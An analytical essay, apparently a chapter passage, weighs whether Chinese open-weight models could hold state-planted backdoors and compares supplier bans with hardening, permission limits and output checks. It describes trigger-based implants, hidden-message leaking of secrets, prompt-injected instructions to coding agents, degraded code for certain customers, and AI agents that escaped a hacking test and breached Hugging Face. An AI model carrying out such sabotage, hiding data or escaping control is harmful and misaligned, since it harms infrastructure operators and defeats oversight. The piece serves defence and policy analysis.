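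Alibaba could investigate this better than any outsider. Its training records should show whether the Beijing address, or others like it, appeared in the practice tasks. It could also retrain a copy without those tasks and see whether the behaviour disappeared. Its cloud business should be able to tell whether the storage address ever existed, who rented it and whether other copies of the model had sent anything there. A live account that had been collecting customers' files would be very strong evidence of an implant. Finding the address thousands of times in the practice tasks would be evidence against one, though sceptics would have to trust that the company had released genuine records.

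Even complete technical records might not identify who gave an order. In the Crypto AG case, the intelligence agencies' own histories of the operation settled the question. An instruction from a ministry, a payment or an engineer's testimony could show who ordered an implant in a model, but no such evidence is publicly known.

Outsiders can also be responsible. Researchers training an agent on Alibaba's cloud had earlier reported that it opened a connection to an unknown outside computer and used their processors to mine cryptocurrency, which they attributed to training. A discussion on sfv's page on the forum LessWrong suggested that the agent might have installed a malicious software package, because such a connection would be of little use to the agent but very useful to a human intruder. The same behaviour could therefore come from a quirk of training, a dishonest developer or an outsider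 who tampered with the developer's tools.

### Why the ambiguity is useful to a state

Insecure code is especially ambiguous evidence of an implant. A model learns from a lot of human code, much of it bad, and small changes in a prompt can alter which patterns it follows. Naming an agency in the prompt might therefore make the model's code worse for no political reason. Censorship training can have the same result if the model partly follows a rule against helping. Sabotage training would reward the model for writing flaws when the name appears. In all three cases an inspector sees more flaws with the name than without it, and the weights contain no record of the cause.

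One example from Booz Allen's tests shows how hard it is to choose between them. When asked for air-defence software, MiniMax M2.5 cited, in its written reasoning, an instruction against helping with military systems. It then wrote the program anyway, but included references to six software packages that did not exist. Booz Allen saw this as part of a pattern in which models comply politely but do worse work. The result could equally come from a conflict between a safety rule and the user's request, and rules against building weapons are not unique to China.

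A state that wanted to hide sabotage could benefit from a model that writes ordinary flaws, such as outdated encryption, into selected customers' code. Criminals could exploit these flaws too, so the state would have little exclusivity, but it could easily deny planting them. Customers could find the flaws one at a time, blame a careless programmer or a mediocre model, and never look for a trigger.

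A state might not need an implant. If its hackers learned that a popular model wrote worse code for American power companies, they could look for the resulting flaws, and the state could tell the developer to leave the fault alone. Inspectors would find no evidence of an implant because there would be none. But this advantage would be unreliable, because the state would not control which flaws appeared or where, and any customer could remove them by testing the finished code.

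Doubt about whether a model contains a backdoor can also hurt its supplier. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, although nobody had publicly proved that they contained a backdoor. The Pentagon had put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies in June. Alibaba denied any military affiliation and sued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. A state that values its technology exports therefore has some reason to want its suppliers cleared, even if it benefits from the doubt in other ways.

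### The same suspicion about American models

A suspicion of sabotage can't be disproved if people treat insecure code as possible sabotage and secure code as a possible sign that the saboteur is waiting for a better moment. Healey's argument about a "kill switch" in Huawei's equipment had the same problem. Kimi K2.5's good score can't prove that the model is safe, but anyone who counts Qwen3-Coder's bad score against Chinese models also has to count Kimi's in their favour.

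A government outside the United States could make the same accusation against American developers, and the Crypto AG case would give it better historical evidence of a supplier's cooperation. Anyone can download Qwen and repeat Cohere's tests, but many leading American models are available only over the internet, so a foreign utility can't examine their weights. China already keeps American models out. Booz Allen notes that no leading American model has the approval Chinese regulators require.

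A model's bias in favour of a government is not good evidence that the government was involved. China Media Project (2025) reported preliminary signs in Qwen models that English-speaking users might face especially targeted management of information. But Osmonbekov (2026) reports that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American models, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. A likely reason is that Chinese-language text on the internet has already passed through Chinese censorship, so Beijing's views could reach these models without a deal with OpenAI or Anthropic.

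Some suppliers may still be riskier than others. Chinese law lets the state compel companies to help it, and the activity of groups such as Volt Typhoon shows that China wants access to American infrastructure. An American utility can reasonably trust Alibaba less than an American developer, and a Chinese utility can reasonably trust it more. But these are reasons to worry about what a supplier might do, and they existed before anyone tested the models. They don't make a stray upload or a badly written program proof that a supplier has hidden an implant.

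Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging* (2026) criticises Washington and Beijing for focusing on who may have AI models instead of what the models do. Researchers can test behaviour the same way whatever the supplier's nationality. Booz Allen says it ran all its prompt versions on every model, so it should already have data on whether Claude writes worse code for a Chinese government agency than for an American one. Publishing that comparison would help foreign buyers judge an American model by the standard Booz Allen applied to the Chinese ones.

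## Does an implant in model weights matter if the system around it is already weak?

Suppose the language model that our town's utility downloaded contains an implant. The implant can only make the model write certain text in certain circumstances. The danger to the town depends on what that text can cause, and on whether an attacker could have done the same damage more easily without the implant.

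### From hidden behaviour to damage

In the August 2026 paper *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Satoshi Matsuoka of RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, traced the steps from hidden behaviour to damage. In the worst case considered, many AI agents carry the same dormant instruction to delete files, and a widely circulated message triggers it. Matsuoka found no public record of such an attack, though researchers have demonstrated its parts separately.

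An implant can harm a single organisation only if four conditions hold. The organisation must deploy the model, and the hidden behaviour must survive any changes the organisation makes to the model. The trigger must reach the model, perhaps in an email or document it reads. The software around the model must let it act on something important, such as a valve, rather than only write text. Finally, there must be nothing that blocks the action or quickly undoes it, such as a safety limit, an alert employee or a good backup.

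Spying also requires that the model have access to a secret, a way to send it out of the network, and someone to receive it. A model on an isolated computer cannot send anything to its owner, whatever its weights contain.

An attack needs all of these conditions, so a defender has to prevent only one, and some are much easier to prevent than others. Making sure that a model has no hidden behaviour is an open-ended task that the available detectors can't complete. But a simple program outside the model can decide whether a particular action is allowed, which is an ordinary security decision. The town could put such a program between the model and the pumps to reject any command that would take the pressure outside a safe range. This would work equally well against an implant, a hacker's instructions and an honest mistake. Matsuoka therefore concludes that the threat is hard to rule out but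 "straightforward to constrain" at carefully designed boundaries.

"Straightforward" may be too optimistic for organisations like the town's utility. Safer agents can be less useful: CaMeL, a research system that enforces limits of this kind, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test of agents with its security guarantee intact. Many people also don't use the protections they already have. In another experiment, a malicious message spread from one agent to the next in OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents. Keeping the agents in a sandbox, which is a sealed-off part of the computer, stopped the spread completely, but none of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations the researchers examined had the sandbox switched on. Written warnings to the agents were much less effective, reducing the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%.

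### Two kinds of weakness

A system can be weak because outsiders get in easily or because the model inside it has too much freedom to act, and these weaknesses have opposite effects on the risk an implant adds, q × (1 − P) × L. Easy entry, such as through a default password on the pump controllers, makes an implant redundant by raising P, the chance that ordinary routes succeed. Unrestricted control of the pumps makes an implant more dangerous by raising q, the chance that it works, because nothing stops the model from disrupting the water supply. An organisation that neglects its passwords will probably neglect its agents' permissions too.

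Giving an agent too much freedom also creates new ways to attack a system without tampering with a model's weights. In July 2025, for example, an attacker used an access token with too many permissions to add an instruction to Amazon's coding assistant, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the instruction in an official release, and only a syntax error stopped it from running. The following month, malware in Nx, a widely used set of programming tools, looked for coding agents on victims' computers and tried to make them search for sensitive files.

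Some models are also easy to mislead, as the US government's tests of DeepSeek agents showed. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that widespread use of Chinese models creates openings for Chinese intelligence "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Those openings are a reason to worry about the models, but they also make an implant less necessary.

The detailed results Matsuoka reports complicate the comparison between countries. Agents built on one DeepSeek model tried to send out users' login details in 37% of the relevant tests, compared with an average of 4% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, did so in 27%.

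An implant would still have an advantage over a malicious instruction, because its trigger can look harmless. In one experiment, combinations of two or three ordinary subject words made an agent retrieve a user's stored information and send it to an outside server. The triggers worked more than 96% of the time on average, with false alarms below 0.3%. Filters that look for suspicious instructions would find little to detect in such a message, though they might still detect the outgoing data. Blocking the agent's access to unknown servers would have prevented the transfer.

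### What model weights could offer a state

No state is publicly known to have used an implant in a released model, so the possible advantages of doing so are inferred from experiments and from how organisations use models.

One advantage of an implant is that it could get into isolated networks. Stuxnet's builders needed people to carry their program into Natanz on USB drives. An organisation that wants AI on a network with no internet connection has to bring in a downloaded model itself, usually with its managers' approval. A date, or something in documents that staff bring in later, could then trigger the implant. The implant would suit sabotage better than spying, because stolen information would have no direct way out.

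An implant may be able to leak data indirectly if staff publish or send out what the model writes. Researchers trained models to conceal a 32-bit secret in ordinary-looking text, and a receiver who knew the method recovered it with 87% accuracy, or more than 97% by combining three texts. But 32 bits is only about four typed characters, so this method could leak a short password over several documents but would be impractical for an archive.

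An implant may also have the advantage of scale, because many products can share one set of weights. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, is built on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's flagship model is built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. An implant in a base model could reach the users of every product built on it, including users who had deliberately avoided the original developer, but it would first have to survive each company's further training.

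Software updates would not remove the implant either. A utility can patch its operating system, reinstall the program that runs the model and change every password without altering the weights. But replacing the model would remove the implant, and developers release better models every few months. Access through a model might therefore not last as long as access through an inverter, which can stay on a roof for decades. The exceptions would be places where replacing a model is slow or expensive, such as an isolated network whose owner has to test and approve each new version.

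A coding model could have a more lasting effect, because the flaws it writes would remain in a company's software after the company stopped using the model. They could also pass for ordinary bad code. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports a test in which Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote code that was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor. The model also systematically wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. Booz Allen's published scores lack this kind of comparison. The comparison makes it less likely that merely naming a customer caused the difference, but it doesn't show whether the cause was sabotage or a side effect of training.

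A 19% relative increase in hackable programs would also be poorly suited to attacking a specific company. If 20% of programs would have been hackable anyway, it would raise that share to about 24%. A state could exploit the added flaws across thousands of companies, but it couldn't count on finding one in the company it cared about.

### A Chinese model in an American investigation

A model can also become part of an organisation's defences. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI that had escaped from a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main website for sharing AI models. They stole login credentials and moved through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend.

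Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to investigate with leading commercial models. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the models' safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. Analysis agents using the model went through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. They did this in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data outside the company. A later technical account from Hugging Face, quoted on the links page skybrian, says the model also helped decipher most of the attacking agents' encrypted code.

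Some headlines went further and said that a Chinese model had defended an American company. Hugging Face's head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, told CNBC that the model had helped contain the attack quickly. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had closely read two later reports on the incident, found no evidence that open models had provided significant defence in real time. The newsletter ChinaTalk concluded that Hugging Face had mostly used GLM-5.2 after the attack to find out what had happened.

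Nothing suggests that GLM-5.2 misled anybody, and China had no obvious reason to cover up for OpenAI's agents. But if the intruders had been Chinese state hackers, a model with an implant could have left one stolen credential off the list. This is an inference, but the conditions for harm would be unusually easy to meet. Investigators have to show the model text that the intruders wrote, so the intruders could put a trigger in it. The model would only need permission to write a report, because the investigators would act on it themselves.

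Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew were affected and began replacing its secrets more widely. The wider replacement would have limited the damage if the model had left affected credentials off its list. A second model from an unrelated developer could also have checked that list. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready" to run on their own machines before an incident. This is sensible, but existing detectors can't vet a model thoroughly enough to rule out an implant.

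### Why a state might decide against it

The owner of an implant in model weights could not be sure that it would work. Backdoors have survived further training in several experiments, but the researchers knew what training would follow and could measure the result. A state would not know how a foreign utility had fine-tuned its copy of the model, or whether the utility had compressed the weights to run on a cheaper computer. Matsuoka notes that no public measurement shows how reliably one implant would survive all these changes. A state could buy the same type of inverter that the utility uses and practise on it, but it could not easily obtain the utility's altered copy of the model.

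More complicated behaviour also takes more work to train. The experiment with ordinary subject words used 2,500 generated examples for each of 50 triggers in every subject area. It also required an agent that could read stored information and contact an outside server, and an implant's owner would have no control over whether the agent could do either.

A state that put an implant in an open-weight model would also have little control over where the model went. McFaul and Bresnick found in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that the Chinese military had asked suppliers for systems using DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, including a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. If Beijing had ordered an implant in one of these models, the implant could end up in China's own weapons.

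Beijing could secretly give its armed forces a clean version of the model, but more people would then have to know why the military needed one. Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies might keep using the public version. A foreign intelligence service that discovered the trigger could use it against them because, unlike the backdoor in XZ Utils, triggers in model weights usually aren't protected by a secret key. Withdrawing the model would not solve the problem, because altered copies would remain in use.

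Exposure of an implant could also hurt the developer's business. Zixuan Li of Z.ai said that Chinese companies needed to be open "right now for people to use our models" (quoted in Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that Chinese developers were trying various ways of making money from free models, with uncertain long-term prospects.

Chinese developers have begun to lose customers over suspicion alone. The American coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, the model that wrote the safest code in Booz Allen's tests. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, Cursor now plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". Proof of an implant would also drive away customers in countries such as Japan and Singapore, which have so far been willing to build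 on Chinese models. Chinese developers therefore still have customers to lose from exposure, though arguably fewer, since American customers may leave anyway.

The risk of discovery would also last as long as anybody kept a copy. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't take them back, and researchers can test the same file again whenever somebody invents a better detector. A company that offers a model only over the internet can replace it overnight, leaving outsiders no copy to examine. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If the chance of discovery were 5% a year, it would reach 40% over ten years. That risk would deter a state that wanted to keep its methods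 secret or its supplier trusted, but not one that expected to use the implant within months.

### Three organisations

The same formula gives very different results for different uses of a model. In all three cases here, the organisation has already deployed a model with an implant. The chance that the implant works, q, is therefore the chance that the trigger arrives, times the chance that the model has the permission it needs, times the chance that nothing blocks the action. Each chance assumes the earlier conditions hold. The numbers are invented, and Matsuoka declines to multiply such chances together because the available experiments differ too much to supply real numbers.

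| Organisation | Trigger arrives | Permission | Not blocked | q | P | Added, as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly defended water utility, model drafts letters | 0.8 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.008 | 0.95 | 0.0004 |
| Well-defended company, agent changes its software | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.324 | 0.10 | 0.292 |
| Isolated network, agent changes equipment settings | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.02 | 0.206 |

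Anybody can write to our town's water utility, so a trigger would probably reach the model. But the model only drafts replies, and the 0.01 allows for the small chance that an employee follows disastrous advice in one of them. The state already has a 95% chance of cutting off the water through the remote login. If a water failure would cost £10 million, the implant adds £4,000 of expected harm.

That result depends on both the weak logins and the model's limited control of the pumps. If the utility secures its logins until P is 0.30, the implant still adds only 0.0056. If it instead gives the model unrestricted control of the pumps, raising the chance of permission to 0.9, the implant adds 0.036. If it does both, the implant adds 0.504, more than 1,000 times the original figure. The town would still be safer than if the utility had given the model that control without securing the logins,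 but much of the remaining risk would come from the model.

At the company, the state wants to get a serious flaw into software that other businesses use. Ordinary intrusion would succeed only 10% of the time. The coding agent can change the code, and it reads the company's files, where it may find the company's name or another trigger for the implant. The main obstacle is the company's code review, which has a 60% chance of catching the flaw. The implant raises the state's chance of success from 10% to about 39%. If the flaw would cost £100 million, the implant adds about £29 million to the expected loss.

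Better checks would greatly reduce the risk that an implant adds. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators it treated its models' "inputs, outputs, and proposed actions as untrusted". If precautions like these reduced the chance of a flaw getting through from 0.4 to 0.05, the implant would add 0.036 instead of 0.292. The same checks would also stop many flaws unrelated to an implant.

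The 0.292 figure may be too high for other reasons. If outsiders could easily mislead the agent with malicious instructions, P might be 0.60, and the implant would add only 0.13. If ordinary attacks failed because reviewers were good at catching bad code, the same reviewers would probably catch more of the implant's code.

The isolated network belongs to a power company, and the state wants to damage its equipment. An ordinary attack has only a 2% chance of success because somebody would have to carry it inside. The model is already inside, and the company has let it adjust settings. The implant raises the state's chance of success to about 23%, even though the trigger may never arrive and other safeguards may stop the attack. The implant adds this much because the network's isolation makes other attacks unlikely to succeed.

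For a state that wanted to spy on the same network, q would be close to zero unless text the model wrote left the building. For sabotage, q would also be zero if the model could read the settings but not change them and staff did not act on its advice. Running an untrusted model on an isolated network can therefore be very safe or very risky, depending on the attacker's goal and how the model is used.

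These calculations all assume an implant exists. A buyer who thinks the chance is 1% should multiply the result by 0.01, which leaves the software company with about £290,000 of expected harm. That could justify more careful review of the agent's code, but the utility would have little reason to spend anything on guarding against an implant in a model that writes letters.

### What "manageable" depended on

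Hiding an implant in model weights makes it harder to find but does not give a state a reason to use it. If a state can already cut off the town's water through the remote login, a second method adds almost nothing, whether it is hidden in a chip, a program or model weights. In the earlier example, an implant aimed at our town cost more to build than the state would gain from it, so it was not worth building even if nobody could ever find it.

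A supplier might be able to add a hidden behaviour to a model much more cheaply, and the same implant could work against many other targets. A state might therefore build it anyway, and our town's copy would contain it, but the town would be in almost exactly the same danger as before. The sceptical argument does not require implants to be rare or easy to detect.

The sceptics' other claim, that organisations can manage whatever risk remains, is harder to defend for model weights. For Huawei, that claim depended on the Banbury inspectors' knowledge of the equipment and on limits to where operators could use it. Nobody understands the weights of a large language model as well as those inspectors understood a base station. Probably no such model, wherever it came from, would meet the standard that the NCSC applied to Huawei's redesigned 5G products.

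In November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in Congress raised a similar concern in a report warning that Chinese models could acquire functions that conventional security evaluations may miss, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Uren replied that this was probably true of any AI system, and that organisations should take it into account wherever a model was made. Uren is right about the detectors, which work no better on American models. But buyers who can't inspect a product have to rely more on their judgement of the supplier, so the supplier's loyalties become more important.

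Britain's other safeguard, limiting what the equipment could do, also works for models. Matsuoka judges that a model on an isolated network where staff review everything that leaves gives much stronger assurance than an unrestricted model from a trusted developer. But Britain's 35% cap also required operators to know whose equipment they were using. Homeland Security News Wire reports that people discovered Rakuten's use of DeepSeek by inspecting the model's configuration files. A utility that bought assistants from three companies to avoid depending on one supplier could end up with three versions of the same base model.

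Limits on a model's permissions also have to last as long as the model is in use. Matsuoka points out that an implant in the weights could exploit permissions the model gains years after its release. The town's utility might correctly decide that a model for drafting letters is harmless, then let it schedule maintenance, and later let it adjust the pumps. Because the weights would not change, the utility might not think to assess the model again.

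## Should a defender first harden its systems or exclude suspect suppliers?

Our town's utility cannot afford to do everything at once. It could secure the remote login and patch its controllers, or it could stop buying from high-risk vendors and remove what they have already supplied. The two options protect against different threats.

| Defence | Effect on ordinary routes | Effect on implants |
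|---|---|---|
| Patching; strong login checks | Closes many of them | Almost none |
| Supplier bans; records of a model's origin | Almost none | Keeps suspect products out, or shows where they are |
| Limited permissions; separated networks; restricted outgoing connections; logging | Reduces the harm | Reduces the harm |

Patching does not affect a function that the manufacturer has hidden in a product, and an update can itself introduce a hidden function. The customers who installed SolarWinds' tampered update were following standard security advice. Banning a supplier does not stop an attacker from using a stolen password. A record of a model's origin lets the owner identify which systems to change if somebody later finds an implant in that model, though the record does not stop an attack by itself.

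Limited permissions and separated networks work against both dangers because they take effect after something has gone wrong. Like the pressure limit on the town's pumps, they work no matter who or what sent the harmful command. So does a rule that blocks connections to unknown servers. Logging doesn't block anything, but it gives staff a chance to notice a problem.

But these shared defences would not stop an inverter built to switch itself off on a certain date, because it needs neither a signal from outside nor access to the rest of the network. The town could protect itself only by keeping that inverter out or, as Britain did with Huawei, by limiting how much depends on one supplier.

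### Fourteen years of removing Huawei

The United States has spent heavily on excluding Chinese suppliers from its telecoms networks. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened these networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" the equipment, as the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) recount in their report on Chinese AI models.

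The programme began in 2022 but was about $3 billion short until late 2024. Carriers had finished 13 of its 126 projects by December 2025 and 53 by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Many carriers could not meet the 8 May deadline. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026) reports that half of the companies that got more time in May blamed supply problems. One company had to move a migratory bird's nest from a pole, and another had to bring materials to Alaska by barge and helicopter.

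Removing a supplier's equipment can itself interrupt service. In February 2026 a carriers' association told the FCC that the May deadline for replacing such equipment could leave rural communities without a connection, partly because data centre construction was taking up skilled workers (Broadband Breakfast's *Telecommunications Providers Struggle to Meet May Rip-and-Replace Deadline* (2026)). It can also be hard to confirm that the equipment is gone. A Utah broadband provider admitted that it could not show it had properly destroyed its foreign equipment, and agreed to pay $11,000 (Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*).

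The government has recovered much of the money. The FCC had borrowed from the Treasury to cover the shortfall, and in September 2026 it returned $3.08 billion from a radio spectrum auction (Krishnan, 2026, *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*). The programme's effect on security is much harder to judge. The programme removes any implants in the old equipment, but nobody has publicly shown that there were any, and Salt Typhoon got into American phone companies through flaws that the operators could have fixed.

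The FCC briefly tried to make carriers fix such flaws. In January 2025 it ruled that a wiretapping law required them to secure their networks against unlawful access, and it proposed that they certify every year that they had a plan for managing cyber risks. On 20 November 2025, under a new chairman, it voted 2–1 to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. The majority thought the ruling had misread the law and would not have worked. It preferred to rely on steps carriers had voluntarily agreed to take, including faster patching, tighter access control and fewer unnecessary outgoing connections.

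Those are the right steps, and two of the three would also help against an implant. But without a binding duty, the regulator has less power to act against a carrier that doesn't take them. Meanwhile, the FCC has continued to restrict suppliers. It has banned new models of Chinese drones and consumer routers, and in July 2026 it voted to bar devices containing key hardware from Chinese companies it considers a security risk, according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*.

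Suspect equipment may therefore be disappearing from American networks faster than default passwords are. One likely reason is that a ban is politically easier than a duty to patch. A ban falls mainly on foreign manufacturers, and the Treasury can compensate the carriers, whereas patching costs domestic companies money every year.

### The order against DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since applied the same approach to an AI developer, ordering civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek. The order became public on 19 October 2026 but had been in force since late July, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. It also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, but it does not apply to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or national security systems.

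Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's online service. The company collects personal details when people open accounts, and anything an official types into its app could reach servers in China, where the state has extensive access to private companies' systems. DHS added that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities. However, the research it cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Flaws in an app don't show what a developer has trained into a model's weights.

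An agency that ran the downloaded weights on its own servers would avoid the data collection, but the order could still cover the tool it used. The case for removing such a tool rests largely on distrust of DeepSeek and China rather than on findings about the product. That distrust may be reasonable, since detectors can't rule out an implant in a model.

DHS encourages agencies that have not yet removed all DeepSeek products to monitor the traffic entering and leaving their networks, keep better logs, control what data can leave and flag unusual activity (CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*). These measures would also help against Salt Typhoon. The order makes them optional and requires only the removal, although agencies will still need the measures afterwards.

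ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that an agency can ask for an exception, but its request must outline any other steps it plans to take to reduce the risk. DHS therefore seems to accept that limits on a model can sometimes replace a ban.

### How far Chinese models have spread

The chairmen of the two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want to go well beyond DeepSeek. Their report of 20 November 2026 followed a seven-month investigation that focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises much of the evidence.

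A search of payments to suppliers would have missed the Chinese models at Airbnb and DoorDash, because neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on running each of 25 families of Chinese models. The public learned of the Chinese origin of Cursor's Composer 2 only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

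The wider figures are harder to interpret. Over the preceding year, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading website for open models. But a download may be a brief trial, and one downloaded copy can serve millions of customers. Uren cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of American demand there went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This leaves out companies that run models on their own machines, as the chairmen point out, and also those that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the share across the whole economy could be higher or lower.

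Price explains much of the demand for Chinese models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text when customers use them over the internet. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the latest independent comparison the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. A utility that rejected Chinese models could therefore pay much more and have less money left to secure its logins.

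The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen would ban Chinese-developed models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, with a narrow process for waivers, from federal systems and contract work. Operators could not use federal cybersecurity grants to buy the models, Yeni Şafak reports. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen also want a national effort to build American open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the AI components in a product. Other recommendations cover sharing threat information and strengthening defences.

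None of the three companies runs a power grid or a water system, so the case studies cannot show how common Chinese models are where an implant could do the most damage. But the proposal for infrastructure is more selective than a general ban and, like Britain's limits on Huawei, focuses on what the product would be able to do. In a July letter to DoorDash, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, the chairmen had called for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive uses and accepted that companies had practical reasons for choosing these models.

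### A vague risk and a costly delay

Uren agrees with much of the report, especially its plan for American alternatives, but calls it "a bit handwavy" about what could go wrong for a company that uses a Chinese model. He thinks the bigger danger is that American developers fail to compete and the United States comes to depend on Chinese ones. He was reassured that the companies appeared to be taking precautions already.

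The chairmen's best reply is that the response to early warnings about Huawei and the Chinese drone maker DJI came far too late, when removal had become slow and expensive. They can make this argument without identifying an implant. They expect the problem to be worse with models, because a company can download a model once, alter it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Tracing those copies and products is much harder than finding a radio on a tower.

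Uren is right that the report doesn't establish a specific risk from hidden behaviour, but the chairmen are also right that waiting for proof can make a product more expensive to remove, because it may be in wide use by then. Their comparison with Huawei treats finding a product and replacing it as one problem, though a model is harder to find than a base station and usually much easier to replace. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to a different model almost immediately. Some rural carriers have needed years to replace Huawei equipment, because new equipment, unlike a model, has to be physically delivered.

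Since the main difficulty is finding the models, keeping records would remove much of the disadvantage of waiting. A utility that knows where every model came from can keep using a cheap one today and replace it within months if the evidence changes. The Trump administration is considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. Public disclosure might mainly embarrass companies into dropping the models. A list passed from each supplier to its customers would be more useful for security, because the customers have to replace the models.

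Dependence can also be a problem when nobody has hidden anything. The chairmen point to new licences that require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and to reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China is repeating Huawei's strategy by giving away model weights and selling the products and services around them. These are good reasons to want alternatives, but they aren't evidence of an implant. Beijing also can't switch off a model file that a company has already downloaded.

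Part of the chairmen's evidence supports hardening instead. According to the chairmen, an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyber attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Removing most of the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost an estimated $4,400. The chairmen also describe break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

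A ban on Chinese models in American companies would not have protected those banks, because the attacker was the one using the model. Anyone can download the same weights and use them against a utility that has never installed Chinese software. Cheap attack tools raise P, the chance that ordinary routes succeed, and a utility can lower P only by improving its own security.

### DoorDash's precautions and its breach

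DoorDash told the committees that it treated its models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. It said it also checked model files with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if anybody alters the file, and allowed only file formats it considered secure. It relied on several overlapping safeguards so that a single failure would not let an attack succeed.

The file checks can stop malicious code and reveal an outsider's changes, but, like a digital signature, they don't help if the original developer trained a backdoor into the weights. To guard against such a backdoor, DoorDash relies on checking the model's proposed actions before they are carried out. The account comes from DoorDash itself and leaves out how strict the checks are and how often they fail.

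Between 22 October and 25 November, while the committees were finishing their report, intruders used AI tools to steal DoorDash customers' phone numbers, email addresses and home addresses, according to Engadget's *DoorDash confirms user data was lost in AI-enabled data breach*. DoorDash has not disclosed how they got in, but it said it had "patched the affected systems", which suggests an ordinary flaw, and it did not mention its Chinese models. If the flaw was ordinary, excluding all 25 families of models would not have prevented the breach. The breach shows that DoorDash's precautions with models covered only one of several ways to lose data, not that they were wasted.

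### What to pay for first

The illustrative figures used earlier give a rough ranking of the town's options. Suppose its network is weak both at the edge and inside, and a suspect product contains an implant that would give a hostile state a foothold. The table shows, for each improvement, the state's chance of cutting off the water if the utility makes only that one.

| Improvement | State's chance of success |
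|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Exclude the supplier | 76% |
| Secure the edge (P falls from 0.95 to 0.30) | 58% |
| Build barriers inside (s falls from 0.8 to 0.1) | 10% |

Excluding the supplier helps least, even though the table assumes that the implant exists. If there is no implant, exclusion achieves nothing, while securing the edge cuts the state's chance from 76% to 24%. Internal barriers have a large effect only if they are good, and a small utility might not be able to make them good enough. But they help however the attacker got in, so the utility doesn't have to guess correctly about its suppliers.

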